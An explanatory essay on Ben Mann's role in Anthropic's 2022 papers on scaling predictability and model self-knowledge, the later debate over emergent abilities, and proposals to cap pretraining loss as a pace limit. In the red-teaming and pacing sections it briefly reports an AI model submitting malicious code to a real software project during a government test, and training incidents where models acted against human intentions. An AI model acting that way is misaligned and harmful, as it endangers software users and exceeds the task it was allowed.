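# Ben Mann and Anthropic's 2022 papers on predictability, surprise and model self-knowledge

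## What are the two papers, and what did Ben Mann do on them?

Ben Mann is an engineer who has worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, since its founding in January 2021. He is a co-author of two papers Anthropic published in 2022 about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. The first is about how far a developer can predict what a bigger model will be able to do, and the second is about whether a model can tell when its own answers are right.

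*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, argues that developers can predict a larger model's average performance quite accurately, but not which particular abilities it will have. Anthropic released the paper on 15 February 2022. Predictability attracts investment, because a company can estimate in advance what a bigger model will cost and roughly how much better it will be. The surprises come later, once the company has trained the model or put it into use. For example, the ability of GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, to add three-digit numbers showed up only at the largest sizes. Ganguli and his colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already made each of their points. They combine those points and add two new experiments and proposals for governments, companies and research funders. They wrote for policymakers, technologists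 who care about the policy effects of their work, and academics. Anthropic's page for the paper also offers a separate policy memo.

In July 2022, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues published the second paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They first tested calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 70% to each of a hundred answers, about seventy should be correct. They then had models grade their own answers by estimating P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is correct. They also trained models to estimate, before any answer was proposed, the probability that they knew the answer to a question, called P(IK) for "I know". Large models were well calibrated and graded their own answers well when the questions came in a suitable format, but their ability to estimate P(IK)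 carried over only partly to new kinds of question. The long-term aim is honesty, since a system cannot report its confidence truthfully without some ability to judge what it knows. The paper is technical, mostly experiments and metrics, and is meant for people who train and evaluate models.

### Terms that both papers rely on

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its parameters are the function's adjustable numbers, and their count is a common measure of a model's size. Kadavath and colleagues worked with four models of between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. By comparison, GPT-3 has 175 billion. During pretraining, a computer goes through a huge amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A pretrained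 model has had only this training. It continues text, so if a user types a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, as in a quiz.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and a probability of one in eight gives a loss of about 2.1. Developers average this over text the model did not see in training. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. A loss of 2.1 corresponds to a perplexity of about 8, as if the model were guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

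A scaling law is a formula, fitted to models that developers have already trained, for predicting the loss of a model that they have not trained yet. It takes the form of a power law. For model size,

L = a × N^(−b)

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants that come out of the fit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 0.1 and that a model with 100 million parameters has a loss of 4.0. Every tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. The loss then falls to 3.2 at one billion parameters, 2.5 at ten billion and 2.0 at 100 billion. Each step needs ten times as many parameters as the one before and buys a smaller drop, but the developer can see the drop coming.

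A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Ganguli and colleagues reproduce three such graphs from earlier research, for model size, amount of training data and computing power. The measured losses lie very close to the line over several orders of magnitude. They compare the three quantities to ingredients in a chemical reaction, where too little of one limits the effect of the others. Developers use the formulas to plan budgets and to catch mistakes, since there is probably a bug if a bigger model does no better than a smaller one.

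A scaling law predicts a model's average loss over all kinds of text, and any single task makes up a tiny part of that text. If one token in a million were the answer to an addition problem (an invented figure), a model could go from getting every addition problem wrong to getting every one right while its average loss barely changed. So loss can fall smoothly across a series of models even when a new ability appears suddenly.

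Few-shot prompting is a way to get a model to do a task without changing its parameters. The user puts several solved examples in the prompt before the real question, and the model continues the pattern. For example, if a prompt contains twenty trivia questions with their answers and then a twenty-first question, the most likely text to come next is an answer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes a model's parameters. People compare the model's answers and record which they prefer, and developers then train the model further so that it gives the preferred kind of answer more often. Public chatbots have had this general sort of training. Kadavath and colleagues looked at RLHF models only briefly, and nearly all their results concern pretrained models.

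### Mann's part in the work

Mann worked on the engineering behind both papers and drafted neither.

The first paper has 30 authors. Symbols beside the names mark four people as core research contributors and six, including Mann, as core infrastructure contributors. Appendix A.1 of the first version lists who did what. Jack Clark, Deep Ganguli and Dario Amodei wrote the paper. Clark constructed the main arguments, and Ganguli ran the technical experiments and made the figures. Mann contributed to the infrastructure for training models across many computers at once and for generating text from them, and he "built the human feedback interface". Workers use this kind of interface to read a model's answers and record their preferences, which become the data for RLHF. Ganguli and colleagues also thank everyone at Anthropic for helpful comments, so Mann may have commented on drafts, although he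 is not among the five colleagues credited with extensive comments.

Mann is thirty-third of the second paper's 36 authors. In Section 7, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues name him as one of six core contributors to the training infrastructure and one of several people who helped with the research cluster, the linked computers on which the work ran. They do not list him among the nine colleagues whose conversations did most to develop the ideas. Kadavath and Jared Kaplan designed and carried out most of the experiments and drafted the text.

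The infrastructure mattered because the conclusions in both papers depend on how results change with model size, and that comparison is only fair if the models differ in little besides size. For the second paper, Anthropic needed four models with the same training setup, each pretrained on 850 billion tokens. Researchers without the infrastructure to train such a series could not have run these experiments.

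This kind of co-authorship is weak evidence of a person's opinions, though. AI companies often list everyone whose work a result depended on, and much of Anthropic's technical staff had worked on the training systems. Mann's name on both papers suggests that he had no serious objection to them, but it does not show that he came up with the first paper's thesis, chose its policy proposals or would defend every sentence. It is better to attribute the first paper's arguments to Clark, Ganguli and Amodei, and the second's to Kadavath and Kaplan.

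### Career and public statements

Mann has a stronger research credit on these subjects from before Anthropic existed. He is listed second on the 2020 GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which made few-shot prompting widely known. Ganguli and colleagues took their addition example from that paper.

Mann described his career in July 2025 on Lenny's Podcast, in the episode *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*. The quotations here come from a machine-made transcript, *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), which Alan Thompson published. Mann said he decided to join OpenAI after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in about 2016. At OpenAI he did research on GPT-3, gave demonstrations that helped the company raise a billion dollars from Microsoft, and moved the model onto Microsoft's systems. He left with the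 group that started Anthropic because they felt "safety wasn't the top priority there". He said he has held about 15 roles at Anthropic, including running security and starting the product team, and that he no longer does AI research.

Since about 2024, Mann has mainly worked on Labs, a team that turns research into experimental products. Anthropic says this approach produced Claude Code, its programming tool, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. In January 2026 the company announced that Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, would join the team, which he and Mann now lead together. In July 2026 Mann signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from AI company employees to the US government.

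Mann's standing as a founder is ambiguous. Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026, and Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, quoted a footnote that describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder". The same footnote leaves him out of the Founder LLC, which holds a single special share with 50.1% of the shareholder vote. Clark, Kaplan, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown decide how to vote that share. All seven co-authored the first 2022 paper, and six co-authored the second. Clark and Dario Amodei worked on the text of the first, and Kaplan on that of the second. A spokesperson told the San Francisco Standard that Mann's role had not changed and that it was still fair to call him a cofounder. Dina also noted that the company's usage had varied. Dario Amodei spoke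 of seven co-founders in 2024, while an Anthropic announcement of 14 October 2026 called Mann a cofounder. The footnote concerns control of the company and has no bearing on who did what in 2022.

Mann named neither paper in the podcast interview, but he touched on the subjects of both. He came closest to the second paper's subject when he described how Anthropic trains Claude with a list of written principles. The model drafts an answer, checks whether the draft complies with a principle, and rewrites it if not. Mann then brought up a common doubt about training a model on its own judgments, which is how a model could improve if it can't see its own mistakes. His answer was to let models run experiments and learn from the results, as scientists do. He did not discuss calibration or how often models see their own mistakes, which Kadavath and colleagues had tried to measure.

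Asked in an interview whether progress had reached a plateau, Mann said of scaling laws that "they're continuing to hold true", and he was surprised that they had held across so many orders of magnitude. But he added that developers had needed to move from ordinary pretraining towards more reinforcement learning to keep the trend going. He compared this to the chip industry, where the density of transistors now matters less than the total computing power in a data center. "You have to change the definition around a little bit", he said. The scaling laws in the first 2022 paper are narrower. They are fitted lines for the loss of models trained to predict data such as text, so his general remark cannot confirm them.

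Mann also listed the ingredients as computing power, data and algorithms, while Ganguli and colleagues list model size instead of algorithms. He said the transformer, the design behind current language models, has a higher exponent than an older design called the LSTM. In the formula above, that means a larger b, so each tenfold increase in scale reduces the loss more.

Scaling laws are part of the reason Mann takes forecasts of superintelligence seriously. In the clip that opens the episode, he put even odds on "some kind of super intelligence" by about 2028. He was more guarded in the full conversation, where he said he mostly defers to forecasters. He noted that the forecast he thought best now pointed to 2028, and said even odds within "a small handful of years" were probably reasonable. Ten years earlier, he said, any such date would have been made up, partly because nobody had scaling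 laws to work from.

Mann sounded more confident about predicting particular abilities than Ganguli and colleagues did in the first paper. He advised people who build products to design for the models of six months or a year ahead, because things that work 20% of the time will start to work all the time. But an ability that works 20% of the time is already visible. Ganguli and colleagues were worried about a harder case, in which smaller models show almost no sign of an ability and a larger one has it.

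## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Ganguli and colleagues attribute four features to large generative models. General performance improves smoothly with scale, but performance on a particular task can jump. Inputs are open-ended. People can ask a model about anything, so an ability may go unnoticed until someone types a prompt that brings it out. Outputs are open-ended too, and it is hard to predict what a model will write even if the prompt stays the same.

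General performance here means both loss and the tendency of models with lower loss to score better on average across many tasks. Performance also improves smoothly on some individual tasks, including a film-rating task that the team tried themselves.

### Three examples of capability jumps

A capability jump is a sharp rise in a model's score on one task after little or no progress at smaller sizes. Ganguli and colleagues use a weather analogy to explain how jumps can coexist with smooth loss. Seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day because single data points vary much more than broad averages. The analogy does not explain why addition should jump and some other task should not, and Ganguli's team acknowledges that it is unclear when or why jumps happen.

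The clearest example in "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got these sums right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. A developer who had only the smaller models would have seen almost no sign of this ability, although the 8% hinted at it. GPT-3 had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody knows how steeply accuracy rose between those sizes.

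The second example is DeepMind's Gopher models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%. Every Gopher model under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. The third example is weaker. When Google researchers roughly doubled the size of a model that writes programs, from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of its programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%. This counts as a jump mainly because the share had barely changed over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

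Ganguli and colleagues wrote that, in their experience, sudden jumps in ability occur in "only a minority of tasks", though they are not especially rare. They called this impression anecdotal and gave no count.

Four months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) introduced the term most researchers have used since. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, they call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models do not. They argue that nobody can therefore predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

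### Harms that nobody had tested for

Open-ended inputs cause a different kind of surprise. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues wanted an example with more serious consequences, so they asked language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. They chose this task because people didn't typically use language models for it, and the researchers think nobody should.

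The data came from the news organization ProPublica and covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It included whether each person committed another crime within two years and their risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will do so. For each defendant, the researchers wrote a short description with age, sex, charge and criminal record. They put 50 labelled examples in the prompt, then compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. A second version of the descriptions also included race.

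They measured accuracy and one kind of bias, the ratio of the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants. A false positive is a person who the system predicts will reoffend but who does not. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal.

| System | Accuracy | False positive ratio, Black to white |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 66% | 1.92 |
| 52-billion-parameter model, race left out | 63% | 1.5 |
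| 52-billion-parameter model, race included | 63% | 2.21 |

The model was not built for this task, yet it was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product. With race in the prompt, its errors were split even more unequally between Black and white defendants than those of COMPAS. Its false positive rates were lower, at 30% for Black defendants and 12.6% for white defendants, against 45% and 24% for COMPAS. (The model's two rates imply a ratio of about 2.4 rather than 2.21, and the researchers do not explain the difference.) The researchers saw no clear trend with model size in another measure of fairness, the ratio of accuracy between the groups. They warn that the data contain measurement errors and biases, and that results on such data are weak evidence of what would happen in real courts.

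Ganguli and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same 1,000 snippets of internet text, half of them toxic, and collected 25 continuations of each. An automatic detector rated how rude or disrespectful the continuations were. Toxicity rose with model size, even after adjusting for the toxicity of the snippet. The researchers were unsure how large the difference would seem to a human reader, and such detectors can be biased against some minority groups.

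Toxicity rose smoothly with model size, and so did the false positive ratio from about 12 billion parameters, so neither of these harms was a capability jump. Ganguli and colleagues present the recidivism result as a case of "abrupt emergence", but their own graphs do not show an abrupt change. Anyone who had tested a few smaller models could have seen the trend. It was a surprise because nobody had run the test, so better forecasts of jumps would not have helped.

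### Does the scoring create the jumps?

The main objection to capability jumps came from three researchers at Stanford. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that a jump often comes from the way researchers score the answers. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, then

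probability that the whole answer is right = p^5

Now suppose that p improves steadily as the models grow:

| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 95% |

Between the first two rows, p rises by half and the exact-match score rises sevenfold. A still smaller model with p at 0.3 would score about 0.2%, so a test of 100 questions would most likely show zero. The model would appear unable to do the task at all, even though it got about 30% of the tokens right. Real errors are not independent, as the three acknowledge, so the formula is only an approximation.

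Schaeffer and colleagues then checked this on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one, the improvement was smooth. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored better than chance on exact match.

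They also reviewed published claims of jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that more than 92% of them used one of two all-or-nothing measures. This may partly reflect how popular those measures are. But for one model family, Google's LaMDA, they could rescore the tasks with a continuous measure, and the jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any, by counting an image as correctly reconstructed only if the error fell below a cutoff.

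This is strong evidence about arithmetic, the clearest of the three 2022 examples, but weaker evidence about the other two. Gopher was private, so Schaeffer and colleagues could not query it, and they did not test Google's program-writing models. They also state that they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI went further in an article about the work, stating in a subheading that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable".

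In a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that people often want a fully correct answer. Someone who asks for the sum of 15 and 23 wants 38, and 37 is not much use to them even if it earns partial credit. Barak makes a similar point in *Emergent abilities and grokking* with an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are like the hurdle, especially those that take a long chain of reasoning, because one wrong step can ruin the result.

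The other reply is that a smooth measure found after the fact is not a forecast. Wei agreed that such a measure would be very valuable if it let people predict a larger model's exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He also noted that when models converted words into phonetic symbols, the loss on the task itself had a sharp bend. Barak adds that people may not know how to break a task into simpler, predictable parts until a model has solved it.

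I find it hard to fault either reply.

 

The objection explains the shape of many curves, but a developer who wants to know next year's exact-match score still needs a forecast. Schaeffer himself took up that problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which starts from the observation that loss is predictable but abilities are hard to predict.

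### Jumps that depend on the random seed

Training is expensive, so developers usually train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues studied many models at each size, varying only the random seed, which determines things like a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 random seeds at each size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but a researcher who trains only one model per size sees a jump whenever one model fails and the next larger one succeeds. With other seeds, the same task can give a fairly smooth curve.

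The two groups remained when the team replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on loss, so scoring alone cannot explain them. The team also found a real threshold in depth, since models with a single layer failed on the longer numbers at every width tested. Some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did.

Zhao and colleagues got a similar result with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. They reset the last part of each model to random values and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times per model. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25% or more. All 80 versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better.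 The smaller model's versions also split into two groups by their loss on the MMLU questions, but the distribution of their general training loss had a single smooth peak.

These are small models, and resetting one part only approximates training from scratch, though it takes less compute. Nobody has trained 80 copies of a model the size of GPT-3. Still, the result makes the 2022 graphs harder to interpret, because one run per size isn't enough to tell whether the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3's addition score was typical for its size or low by chance.

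### Forecasting task scores

Developers usually forecast a larger model's task score in two steps. They predict its loss from a scaling law, then convert that loss into a score with a formula fitted to smaller models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined the second step on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores followed loss smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. Scores jumped on some of the remaining tasks, but on others they fell as models improved, went up and down, were too noisy or showed no trend. The pattern could also change with the setup. Scores on one test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study and went up and down in another.

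Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had better results by leaving loss out. They predicted accuracy Q directly from C, the amount of computation used in training:

−log Q = A / C^α

A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. On twelve tests, the formula predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. However, the fits included only models that scored at least 5 points above chance. This excludes the case that worried Ganguli and colleagues, in which smaller models show almost no ability.

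Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues addressed that case in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026). They gave small models hints, such as part of a worked solution, so that even weak models got some answers right. Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints grew, and a bigger hint had much the same effect as a bigger model. They fitted one formula covering both model scale and hint size, then set the hint size to zero to predict how a large model would do without hints.

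The largest model in their main series scored 25.9% on GSM8K. They predicted this score to within 3 points using only models trained with a thousandth of that model's computation or less, while an ordinary scaling law's prediction was 13 points too low. They needed several training runs for most model sizes. With one run per size, the average error across their forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2, which is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' findings about random seeds.

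This answers much of Wei's challenge, but the large models already existed, so the researchers were predicting scores they had set aside rather than future ones. The best forecasts also relied on a second, stronger model that was given the full solution and steered the small model's choice of words. Only one of the five model families was designed for studying scale, which Van Adrichem and colleagues say makes it hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes from their method.

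### What researchers agree on

Researchers broadly agree that loss is easier to forecast than task scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes forecasts of task performance as "substantially noisier and less reliable", and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calls reliable prediction a continuing challenge. Few researchers dispute that all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look sudden. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues conclude from earlier research that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it.

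It is less clear how closely abilities follow loss. According to 2024 research cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), an ability often appears once loss falls below a certain threshold, whatever the model's size. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues goes further and assumes that models with the same loss on the same training data have the same abilities, even if nobody can list those abilities in advance. The Qwen2.5 experiment seems to conflict with this assumption, since general loss varied smoothly across runs while MMLU results fell into separate groups.

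Researchers also have not settled how common sudden jumps are after accounting for scoring, test size and random seeds. The 2022 estimate that they occur on a minority of tasks is still an impression. Every forecasting method described here needs an existing test, so none would have prompted a developer to check how a language model answers questions about reoffending.

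## What did the authors ask for, and what has been done?

Ganguli and colleagues expected companies to keep building and releasing large models for reasons of money, science and prestige, despite the risk of surprises. Most of their policy proposals are meant to change those incentives or limit the damage.

### Why predictable loss speeds up development

Ganguli and colleagues say that scaling laws "de-risk" investment. In most speculative research, a company doesn't know how much it will have to spend or what it will get back. A scaling law removes much of the doubt about cost, because it gives the computing power needed to reach a certain loss. If a product's value also rises smoothly as loss falls, the company can estimate its return too, without knowing which abilities the new model will have. For example, a search company can't tell in advance which queries a better model will help with,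 but its income depends on the average over all of them.

Scientists want large models because they need them for research in fields such as law, education and healthcare, and because they can judge a new algorithm by whether it improves on the existing scaling law. A frontier model is also good advertising that helps a company recruit researchers and sell unrelated services, and governments may see it as a source of national pride.

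None of these motives depends on knowing what the model can do, so a company can have good reasons to train, announce and release a model before anyone has found its harmful abilities.

The paper lists several things that hold developers back: the cost of training (several million dollars for GPT-3, by one estimate), the shortage of engineers who can do it, known safety problems, and the lack of standards for releasing a model responsibly. The lack of standards is an odd barrier, because it means a company has to write its own policies but also has no outside rule to stop it from releasing a model early.

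As evidence, Ganguli and colleagues point to a burst of announcements that began about a year after GPT-3, when companies in China, Israel, South Korea, Britain and the United States presented language models with between 100 and 530 billion parameters. Over the same period, universities produced a shrinking share of the results that needed the most computing power, and the largest freely downloadable language model had 20 billion parameters. This evidence fits the argument about incentives, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that GPT-3 impressed people and rivals copied it. The authors do not try to separate the two.

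### The film-rating experiment

Ganguli's team ran a small experiment to show how a company might use a scaling law to decide whether a product is worth building. They chose film recommendations because these have obvious commercial value and few people used language models for them.

The data came from MovieLens, a collection of one million ratings that about 6,000 people gave to about 4,000 films, on a scale of 1 to 5. For each test rating, the researchers wrote a sentence that gave the person's age, gender and occupation, listed up to 500 of their other ratings, and ended just before the rating of a new film. The model's prediction was the average of the numbers 1 to 5, weighted by the probability it assigned to each as the next token. If a model assigned 50% to a 4 and 50% to a 5, for instance, its prediction was 4.5.

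They measured the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical distance between the predicted and actual rating, with large misses counting extra.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.91 |
| Smallest language model | 1.06 |
| Each film's average rating | 0.98 |
| Largest language model | 0.94 |
| Best specialized system | 0.82 |

The smallest model did worse than a method that ignores the person and predicts the film's average rating. The largest did slightly better than that method, although nobody had trained it to recommend films. The error fell smoothly as model size increased, so the researchers extended the trend and estimated that a model would need 800 trillion parameters, more than 4,500 times as many as GPT-3, to match the best specialized system.

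A company that saw this forecast would probably drop the idea, so scaling laws can discourage investment as well as encourage it. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that language models were unlikely to become commercial recommendation systems in this form for several years, and might not be worth the cost even then. They added that a different experiment, such as training a model specifically on film ratings, might have justified the spending. The figure of 800 trillion is uncertain because it depends on the trend continuing far beyond the models tested and on nobody finding a better algorithm.

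### The five recommendations

The paper ends with five recommendations:

1. Give academics more computing power.
2. Get better at red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its faults before release.
3. Try new ways of governing AI companies, including regulation.
4. Build better tools for evaluating models.
5. Study capability jumps, as the researchers discussed in the previous section have since done.

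There has been some progress on all of the paper's recommendations, but the paper deserves little of the credit. Several of the efforts were already under way in 2022, and the paper cites some of them as models to follow.

**Computing power.** Ganguli and colleagues wanted countries to set up national research clouds, with free or subsidized computing for academics. They argued that this was affordable by the standards of big science, since a model like GPT-3 cost between one and ten million dollars to train, while the Large Hadron Collider cost five billion to build. That comparison was soon out of date. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. A US government task force was already planning a National AI Research Resource when the paper came out, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot version in January 2024. Agencies and companies,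 including Anthropic, contributed computing time, data or access to models. Academics with a grant of computing time can study models and train small ones, but they are still far from being the "counter-weight to industry" that Ganguli and colleagues hoped for.

**Red teaming.** The paper asked developers to test their own models and publish their methods and data. Anthropic did so in August 2022, when a team that again included Ganguli and Mann released a dataset of 38,961 attacks on its models. Governments now run such tests too. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute described a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute says no harm resulted. Red teaming is meant to uncover dangerous behavior like this, but the test also exposed people outside it to that behavior.

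**Governance.** The paper suggested that a private company could have board members who represent civil society or academia instead of investors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust resembles this. As Stan (2026) explains in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, the trust can appoint some of the company's directors and advises its leaders on AI risk and effects on society. Its members are supposed to be independent, so they own no shares in Anthropic and are paid only for their time. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, joined in July 2026. The trust shares power with the founders' voting group, which holds a majority of the shareholder vote.

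The paper also called for voluntary good practice to become law over time, and mentioned the European Commission's draft AI legislation, which became the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers. The Next Web reported a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). These powers go well beyond the paper's examples, most of which were voluntary for companies.

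**Evaluation tools.** Ganguli and colleagues especially wanted tools that search for unknown abilities, because a fixed test only measures abilities that someone has thought of. Evaluation has since become its own field, but it isn't keeping up with the models. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

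METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, where success is harder to check. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results clearly useful, so it seems that people will have to keep designing evaluations for now.

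The paper also called for outside auditing of AI companies. METR now does some of this. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR got extensive access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

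### Can loss set a speed limit?

In July 2026 Mann signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with more than 1,100 signatures from AI company employees. The signatories wanted more than audits, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A central worry is that AI systems will increasingly do the research that produces their successors, faster than people can supervise it.

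Companies need something to measure if they are to agree on a pace. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he published OpenAI's internal figures for successive models and argued that companies should compare their models this way. Under his proposal, they would set "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

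Loss has some clear advantages for this purpose. Developers already track it, and Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. The 2022 paper also suggests that a developer with a good scaling law could estimate before training whether a planned model would cross the limit.

The same paper also suggests the main weakness of a limit on loss: people cannot tell from it which abilities a model just below the limit will have. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point about OpenAI's graph, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Pachocki himself acknowledged four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis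 of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: loss is hard to compare between companies, it is remote from tests that people can act on, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He co-authored both 2022 papers and was lead author of the 2020 study that supplied the scaling-law graphs in the first, so he has no reason to play down the value of loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He also published Anthropic's own loss curve. But he argues that loss has three drawbacks as a basis for a limit.

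One gap is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

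| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet their scores differ by 22 points. A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss still matters, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o without the reasoning training that o1 and o3 had. But a speed limit needs an upper bound on what a model can do, and Kaplan concluded, according to Faisal, that loss tends to give only a lower bound.

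Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he argues that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be very capable. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but there are probably subtler ones.

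Kaplan also expects that limiting only pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed exercises in this kind of training contributed to some recent incidents.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much a cap on loss would slow AI progress, using models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those trained to reason, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as capability at the frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies' private models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly once a cap had pushed companies to put all their effort into other methods.

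These figures change how the 2022 distinction between predictable loss and unpredictable abilities applies. GPT-3 and Gopher were only pretrained, so loss summarized everything they had learned. Today a large part of a model's ability comes from training that pretraining loss does not measure. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A forecast based on that curve alone would have missed most of the progress between them. The curve may be imperfect, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period and used little test data.

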